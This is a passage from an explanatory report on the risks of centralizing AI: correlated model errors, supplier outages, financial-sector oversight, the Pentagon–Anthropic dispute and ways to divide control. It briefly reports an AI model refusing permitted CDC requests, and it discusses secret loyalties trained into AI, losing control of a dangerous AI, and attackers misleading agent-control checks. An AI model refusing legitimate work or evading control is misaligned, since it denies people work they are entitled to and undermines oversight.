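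A second provider also helps much less if customers cannot switch. Suppose 100 hospitals split evenly between two providers and stay with them. Each hospital still has a 1% chance of losing service. A failure that hits all 100 becomes much rarer, but the chance that at least 50 lose service rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Switching also requires spare capacity, as under the power grid's N−1 rule, and AI companies short of chips may have little.

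### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An AI provider can also fail while its service is running normally, if its model gives a wrong answer. A hospital might use a second model to catch such errors, but this works only if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a separate set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with more answers to choose from, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

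Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is tempting, two models that work differently may both choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in tests of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They then scored the pair's agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

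The pairs with the most similar underlying writing patterns averaged 0.17, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09. So different models share errors, but probably less than the 60% figure suggests. Tieman and Markou warn that two models from different companies are not necessarily independent.

Programming is a more practical test, because several models can write the same program and a majority vote can decide its output. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tried this with twelve models and 224 problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). A single program passed every test 88% of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91%. The gain would have been more than twice as large if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, voting achieved less than a third of the possible gain. Knight and Leveson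 had earlier found that programs written by separate teams of human programmers also often failed on the same inputs.

Kim and colleagues found that better models have more errors in common, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The two teams measured different things, since models can fail the same test of a program without giving the same wrong output. Many of the models in both studies are also much weaker than today's best.

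Forecasting errors look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible causes. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, which could distort the result.

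### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock like crop disease.

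In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two companies hire one candidate each, one after the other. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second company has to take the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes. A separate ranking would give it a fresh judgment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, both companies can have good reason to choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people overall without it.

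The loss from monoculture may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on that loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

The harm can still fall heavily on particular people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, although some of them may have been poor candidates. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) similarly argues that applying to several banks for a loan may amount to little more than applying to one. A patient who seeks a second opinion could have the same problem if both hospitals' models miss the same disease.

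But variety does not always make up for lower accuracy, so a second model is most useful when it is nearly as good as the first. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, employers did best with the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike. In the programming study, groups of five programs from one model were right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups, even though the mixed groups gained more from voting.

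### Failures at shared suppliers

Businesses buy most of their language models from a few companies. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these figures. But even if its split between the three is wrong, a serious fault at any of them would probably affect many organizations.

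Two failures at other technology suppliers show how this can happen. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to its software for detecting attacks on Windows computers. The update called for 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing piece, it accessed memory it should not have and crashed the whole computer.

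CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million computers. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so staff had to delete the faulty file by hand on each one. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over several days. By July 25, about 97% of the affected systems were back online.

Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed, but many of them belonged to organizations that provide essential services. These organizations had separate owners and networks, yet they all received the same faulty update, much as AT&T's switches did before the 1990 telephone failure. Some had chosen to delay installing new versions of the software, but that setting did not cover this kind of update.

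Amazon's cloud failure of October 20, 2025, began with a safety feature. Amazon uses software to automatically maintain the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on. It runs three copies in separate groups of data centers so that one can take over if another fails. In Northern Virginia, one copy fell behind and replaced a newer set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no addresses.

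Engineers restored the addresses by hand in under three hours, but because of the backlog, Amazon's services took about 15 hours to recover fully. The failure disrupted Snapchat, several British banks and the AI search company Perplexity. Customers could switch to working copies of their data in other regions only if they had set these up beforehand.

In November 2026, several large organizations had outages within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, give the reported causes:

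- November 11: Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer.
- November 13: A fault in the FAA's communications network grounded flights nationwide.
- November 16: A software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had a separate system outage.
- November 17: An internal update disrupted some of Apple's services, a technical problem affected sign-ins at the hotel company Marriott, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down during maintenance.

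The US government and the companies said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Someone breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

The November outages are therefore poor evidence of a common-cause failure, though AI may have contributed indirectly to one of them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on security patches that followed the AI-assisted discovery of serious flaws in the programming language PHP. If AI keeps finding flaws in widely used software, many organizations will have to install urgent patches at the same time, and a bad patch could become a common cause of failure.

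### How clearing houses absorb a default

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments put a few central institutions, called clearing houses, in the middle of the derivatives market to make it safer. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Banks had traded many of them privately with one another, so when Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it was hard to tell who would lose money. In 2009, G20 leaders agreed that standardized derivatives should go through clearing houses, and the United States and the European Union then wrote this into law.

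A clearing house stands between the two sides of each contract, so banks deal with it instead of each other. Suppose bank A owes B $100 million, B owes C the same amount, and C owes A the same amount. If B fails, C may lose its money and be unable to pay A. With a clearing house, what each bank owes cancels out what it is owed, so nobody owes anything.

Debts do not usually cancel so neatly, so a clearing house also prepares for losses. Suppose a member fails and the clearing house loses $130 million closing out its contracts. It covers the loss in a fixed order:

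1. It takes the $100 million of collateral that the failed member had deposited.
2. It takes the $10 million that the member had paid into a shared default fund.
3. It pays $5 million from its own capital.
4. It takes the remaining $15 million from the other members' payments into the fund.

This worked well for Lehman's interest-rate contracts at the London clearing house LCH. The contracts had a face value of $9 trillion, and LCH closed them out within about three weeks, using only around a third of Lehman's collateral. But when a single electricity trader defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm in 2018, the other members lost €107 million.

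The clearing house itself becomes a critical point because all its members depend on it. If its losses exceeded its resources, or its computers failed during a crisis, every member could be affected at once. A clearing house can also strain its members by protecting itself. In March 2020, clearing houses around the world demanded roughly $300 billion in extra collateral when cash was scarce. In 2012, the United States designated eight payment, clearing and settlement institutions as systemically important "financial market utilities" and put them under stricter supervision.

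Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reports that regulators and risk managers see clearing houses' dependence on a few technology companies as a barrier to resilience.

Central clearing suggests that a critical central institution can be acceptable if the law requires it to prepare for failure. But a clearing house can measure its members' positions every day and collect money in advance to cover losses. An AI provider cannot estimate the harm from a wrong diagnosis as easily, and money would not undo that harm.

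### Supervising critical suppliers

European and British financial regulators now supervise some of the technology companies that banks depend on. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. According to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026), outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the regulators' first annual report.

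DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's three financial supervisors used these registers to work out which suppliers were critical, based on how many important firms relied on each one and how hard it would be to replace. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists the 19 companies they designated in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom.

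One of the three supervisors takes the lead for each company. It can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. A company that withholds information can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue. Companies do not have to follow the recommendations, but as a last resort national regulators can order banks to stop using a company that refuses. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives European regulators over American cloud companies.

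In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party only if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it (HM Treasury, 2024). The first four it designated were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have supervised them jointly since July 13, 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators can make and enforce rules for these companies, but only about the resilience of the services they provide to the financial sector. Banks remain responsible for their own backup plans.

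These laws centralize rule-making but not ownership or operation. A supplier does not need the regulators' permission to sell to banks. A hospital that uses the same cloud may benefit if the supplier becomes more reliable, but the financial regulators have no duty to protect the hospital.

Specialist AI companies may be supervised next. At a meeting in Paris in early December 2026, officials indicated that DORA supervision was likely to extend to them, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that a British parliamentary committee has also said the government may need to designate particular AI firms.

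### Central oversight without a single system

The best safety argument for central oversight is that one body can see risks that nobody else can. A bank might pay for two AI models and not know that both run in the same Amazon data centers. Its regulator could learn this from the registers and also see whether most other banks had made the same choice.

Centralization can also speed up repairs. CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty update from one place, while thousands of customers acting separately would have needed much longer to find the cause. But central distribution had also spread the fault, and CrowdStrike could not repair the crashed computers centrally.

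A single system could still be safer than several if it were reliable enough. If the two providers in the earlier example shared a tenth of their failures, one provider would have to be about nine times as reliable as either of them to match the pair. If they shared half, it would have to be only twice as reliable. So the more alike AI models become, the less safety a country loses by depending on one of them. Regulators could accept one very reliable provider or try to make providers' models less alike.

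Much depends on what the central rules require. If a regulator made every hospital use the same approved model, a fault in that model could affect all of them. A single safety test for all models could have a similar effect, because developers would work to pass it and might all miss whatever it left out. Requiring hospitals to have a tested backup, without naming a product, would keep more variety. It would also cost more, since each hospital would have to pay for the backup and train staff to use it.

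A rule requiring gradual updates would reduce the danger even where everyone uses the same product. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of computers and waited, perhaps 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But urgent security patches would also arrive more slowly, giving attackers more time to exploit known flaws. A regulator could allow faster release for those patches, but they would then carry the greatest risk of spreading a mistake.

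A backup that does not use AI often shares the fewest causes of failure with an AI model. A hospital can return to paper records and its doctors' own judgment if it keeps enough staff and they practice working without the model.

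## Who would gain power from central control, and how could it be divided?

Central control over AI would give its holder a different kind of power from central control over electricity. An electricity company can raise prices or cut off a customer, but it cannot choose what the customer does with the power. An AI provider may be able to do much more:

- Refuse tasks: a model can decline to help with a weapon, or with a lawful job that its developer dislikes.
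- Shape answers: training can make a model favor one medicine, company or political party.
- Observe users: a provider that runs the model on its own servers can monitor what people ask it.
- Change behavior remotely: the same provider can replace the model overnight for every customer.

How much of this a provider can do depends on where the model runs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. In 2025, it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the refusals. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to obstruct the agency.

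Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, the version it supplies to defense agencies. It cannot see their prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. Any change requires Anthropic to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. But even a customer that runs its own copy depends on choices the developer made in training, and tests may not reveal all of them.

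*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists five kinds of power that AI affects: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. An electricity supplier has mostly economic power, but a model that millions of people consult could also influence what they believe, and one that officials rely on could affect who receives a benefit. The paper argues that some AI systems have become centers of power themselves, but companies and governments can already gain a great deal of power by controlling them.

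### What each form of control would give its holder

A central owner would gain the most power, because it would decide what the model learns, who can use it and at what price. It could also build in a bias before anyone outside saw the model.

Even without owning the model, a central operator could see how people used AI across the whole system and could slow, stop or prioritize their work. The ability to stop a dangerous agent would also let the operator cut off a newspaper or a political opponent.

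Even if a central rule-maker never saw any conversations, it could require every model to refuse to help with pathogens, for example, or to criticize the government. Published rules are at least easier to challenge than hidden choices in training.

A central gatekeeper could keep a developer out of the market. It might also use the threat of exclusion to win concessions that have little to do with safety.

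### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded new terms allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI's surveillance capabilities when they wrote existing law.

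On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that this was the first such designation of an American company.

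The government's supporters argue that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the military fights. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, says a company can decline the Pentagon's business but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." A Pentagon official said Anthropic had wanted the military to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to the two restrictions. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular operations and that its limits reflected what its models could safely do.

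Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the law at issue in her case covered sabotage by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not one. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

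The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached a different result in September under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

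In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

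In April, after both courts had issued interim rulings, MeriTalk reported that contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it for other work, and that Anthropic could still work with other agencies. The later rulings appear to leave these terms mostly unchanged.

Competition limited the power of both the Pentagon and Anthropic. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. Anthropic also had many other customers. If one company had supplied all frontier AI, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms or compel it to change them. If the government had owned the only developer, no supplier could have refused. Limits on surveillance would then have depended on the law and on officials' willingness to follow it.

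### One government-backed project or several?

Some proposals would go further and combine the leading developers into a single project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, examines this idea for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought calls its analysis rough and its conclusions very uncertain.

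The main arguments for a single project are better security and less pressure to race. Thieves would have fewer systems to attack, and the project could use the government's best defenses. Its developers would have no Western rivals to beat, so they could spend more time on safety. Pooling computing power might widen the American lead over China, which would make it easier to pause at a dangerous moment.

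Each benefit has a weakness. China might respond by centralizing its own development and trying harder to steal the project's models. Government could also provide or require strong security at several companies and regulate the race between them. Competition can improve safety when companies look for faults in one another's systems or customers prefer safer products.

The main argument against a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the public might get less access to the best AI. The project would probably be close to the government, which would remove another independent check. Insiders might train the AI to have "secret loyalties" to a small group that could later use it to seize power. Rules could forbid this, but Forethought doubts they would restrain a project that had become extremely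 powerful.

A simple calculation shows why safety and abuse of power point in opposite directions. Suppose each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

A single project would therefore be safer unless its own chance of an accident was above 23%. Having several projects similarly raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs to break into only one of them.

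Now suppose insiders instead have a 5% chance of secretly taking control of each project. If one honest project can expose or stop the others, the insiders must control all five to succeed. The chance of that is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, compared with one in 20 for a single project. In Varian's terms, accidents are a weakest-link problem, while resistance to abuse is closer to a best-shot problem.

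The second result is too optimistic because it assumes that an honest project is nearly as capable as a corrupt one and that the five fail independently. A government that can threaten any developer with exclusion might be able to pressure all five at once. Still, the example shows that it matters how close rivals are in ability and how much they depend on the same government.

Forethought's best guess is that having only one AGI project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it could concentrate power. It recommends work that would help whether there is one project or several. Forethought has since considered an international project modeled on Intelsat, which many countries set up to run a shared satellite network. A US-led coalition would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure and divide votes among its members. Several governments would share control of the project's owner,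 but they would still rely on one project.

### National champions and regulatory capture

Even with several companies in the market, a few may become too powerful. American AI leaders often argue that the country's biggest companies must be free of new restrictions to stay ahead of China. Sitaraman and Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that depending on these companies is itself a security risk. A government that contracts out its technical work may pay high prices for poor results, and it loses staff who could judge what it is buying.

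Sitaraman and Pascal propose publicly owned data centers and models alongside private ones, and utility-style rules to keep the private market competitive. A public model would have given the Pentagon another option in its dispute with Anthropic. But that option would also have made it easier for the Pentagon to get around a supplier's objections, so a public model would need its own limits on use.

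Regulating the leading companies raises the opposite worry, that they will capture the regulator. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the major developers slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called this an attempt to form a cartel. He also said that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, was too closely connected to Anthropic's investors and staff.

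Erick Erickson agrees with Sacks in his Vindicator opinion column, *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026). He points out that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years, and argues that audits would likewise protect large AI companies from startups. He would rather hold developers liable for the harm their products do, because the cost of liability grows with a product's effects.

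The airline case is good evidence that capture can happen, but there is little evidence that it has happened in AI. The column shows that Anthropic has a motive and useful connections, but it identifies no decision that a regulator made for Anthropic's benefit. Congress has not yet created a federal licensing system for AI companies to capture. Federal officials also acted against Anthropic twice in 2026, through the Pentagon's ban and the June export controls.

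Those actions suggest a different danger, that a government will use its regulatory power against companies that criticize it. Lin's ruling is stronger evidence of this danger than the column offers of regulatory capture, although the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar free-speech claim. An AI regulator would need safeguards such as fixed terms for its leaders, published reasons for its decisions and quick court appeals to protect it from both companies and politicians.

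### Ways to coordinate safety without one owner

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would divide authority over AI among institutions that can check one another. The table lists six ways to divide control without giving all AI to one owner. Some have worked in other networks, while others are new proposals.

| Design | What it would control | Who would hold the power | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
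| Binding reliability standards | Backups, updates and incident reports | Industry drafts the rules and a public regulator approves them | Large companies shape the rules, or the rules arrive too late |
| Independent system operator | Shared activity in real time | A body independent of AI suppliers and users | It misuses what it sees, or stops everyone by mistake |
| Standard interfaces | How models, tools and agents connect | Whoever maintains the standard | One company steers it, or a flaw affects every user |
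| Portability | Whether customers can change models | A regulator sets the duty and customers choose | The new model behaves differently |
| Competing private auditors | Developers' safety practices | Auditors that the government authorizes | Developers choose the most lenient auditor |
| Policy enforcement on network connections | What agents may send or do | The organization that uses the agents | Attackers mislead the checks, or harm occurs outside the network |

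Binding standards like those for the power grid could require AI suppliers to release updates gradually and hospitals to test their backups. Companies would contribute technical knowledge that a regulator lacks. They may also need a public body to bring them together, because rivals who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law. The greatest difficulty is speed, since the grid took decades to get binding rules and AI models change within months.

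An independent system operator is harder to adapt to AI. A grid operator keeps supply and demand in balance, but AI as a whole has no equivalent quantity to manage. An operator would make more sense for a particular shared activity, such as the medicine orders in the earlier example of twenty hospitals. A national operator for all AI agents would need to know what everyone was doing with them, which would be a dangerous amount of information for one body to hold.

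Developers have begun to create standard interfaces. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate with each other. A published standard can let products connect without one company's permission, as the Part 68 rules did for telephones. But a standard does not make the connected products safe or make two models behave alike.

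Portability therefore requires a common interface and a way for customers to take their data, instructions and test cases with them. Customers would also need to check the new model's work. The Pentagon gave its departments up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. A hospital could not wait that long in an emergency, so it would need a second model tested and ready. Portability would still reduce a supplier's power over its customers in ordinary disputes about prices or terms.

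Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorize and oversee several competing private auditors. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met an auditor's higher standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball prefers this to a central regulator, which he expects to adapt too slowly, and wants auditors to try different approaches. The auditors would examine a company's practices as a whole, because thresholds for individual models soon go out of date.

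Ball's proposal would give no single auditor control over the industry, but auditors would have a reason to please the developers who pay them. If one auditor failed 10% of its clients and another failed 2%, developers would tend to choose the second even if the first was right. Ball includes safeguards against auditors competing to be lenient. The government could also assign auditors at random, but that would remove much of the competition Ball wants. Because participation is voluntary, the most careless developer might stay out. People harmed through misuse of a certified model could also lose the right to sue its developer.

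Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, would put controls on an agent's connections instead of relying on the agent to follow instructions. Their proposed system works as follows:

1. An organization writes its policies in a central program that its agents cannot change.
2. That program sends the policies to a "sidecar," a small program that runs beside each agent.
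3. The sidecar intercepts every message or request the agent tries to send.
4. Fixed rules decide clear cases, such as an attempt to contact an unapproved supplier. A separate system judges cases that depend on context, such as whether an order should include a patient's diagnosis.
5. The sidecar allows the action, removes sensitive information, blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

The policy is set centrally but enforced beside each agent, much as a grid combines common settings with equipment at individual plants. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still mislead the system that judges context, and that the system cannot follow data once the data leaves the organization. In the medicine example, a sidecar could limit one hospital's orders but would have no information about orders from the other nineteen. If one company or government agency wrote the policies for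 every organization, it could block agents across the economy, and its mistakes would spread just as widely.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about which uses of AI to allow, and none of the six designs would have settled that. Congress could settle it by law, setting the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons whichever company supplied the model. Someone outside the Pentagon would still have to check how it used AI in classified systems, which Anthropic had no way to do.
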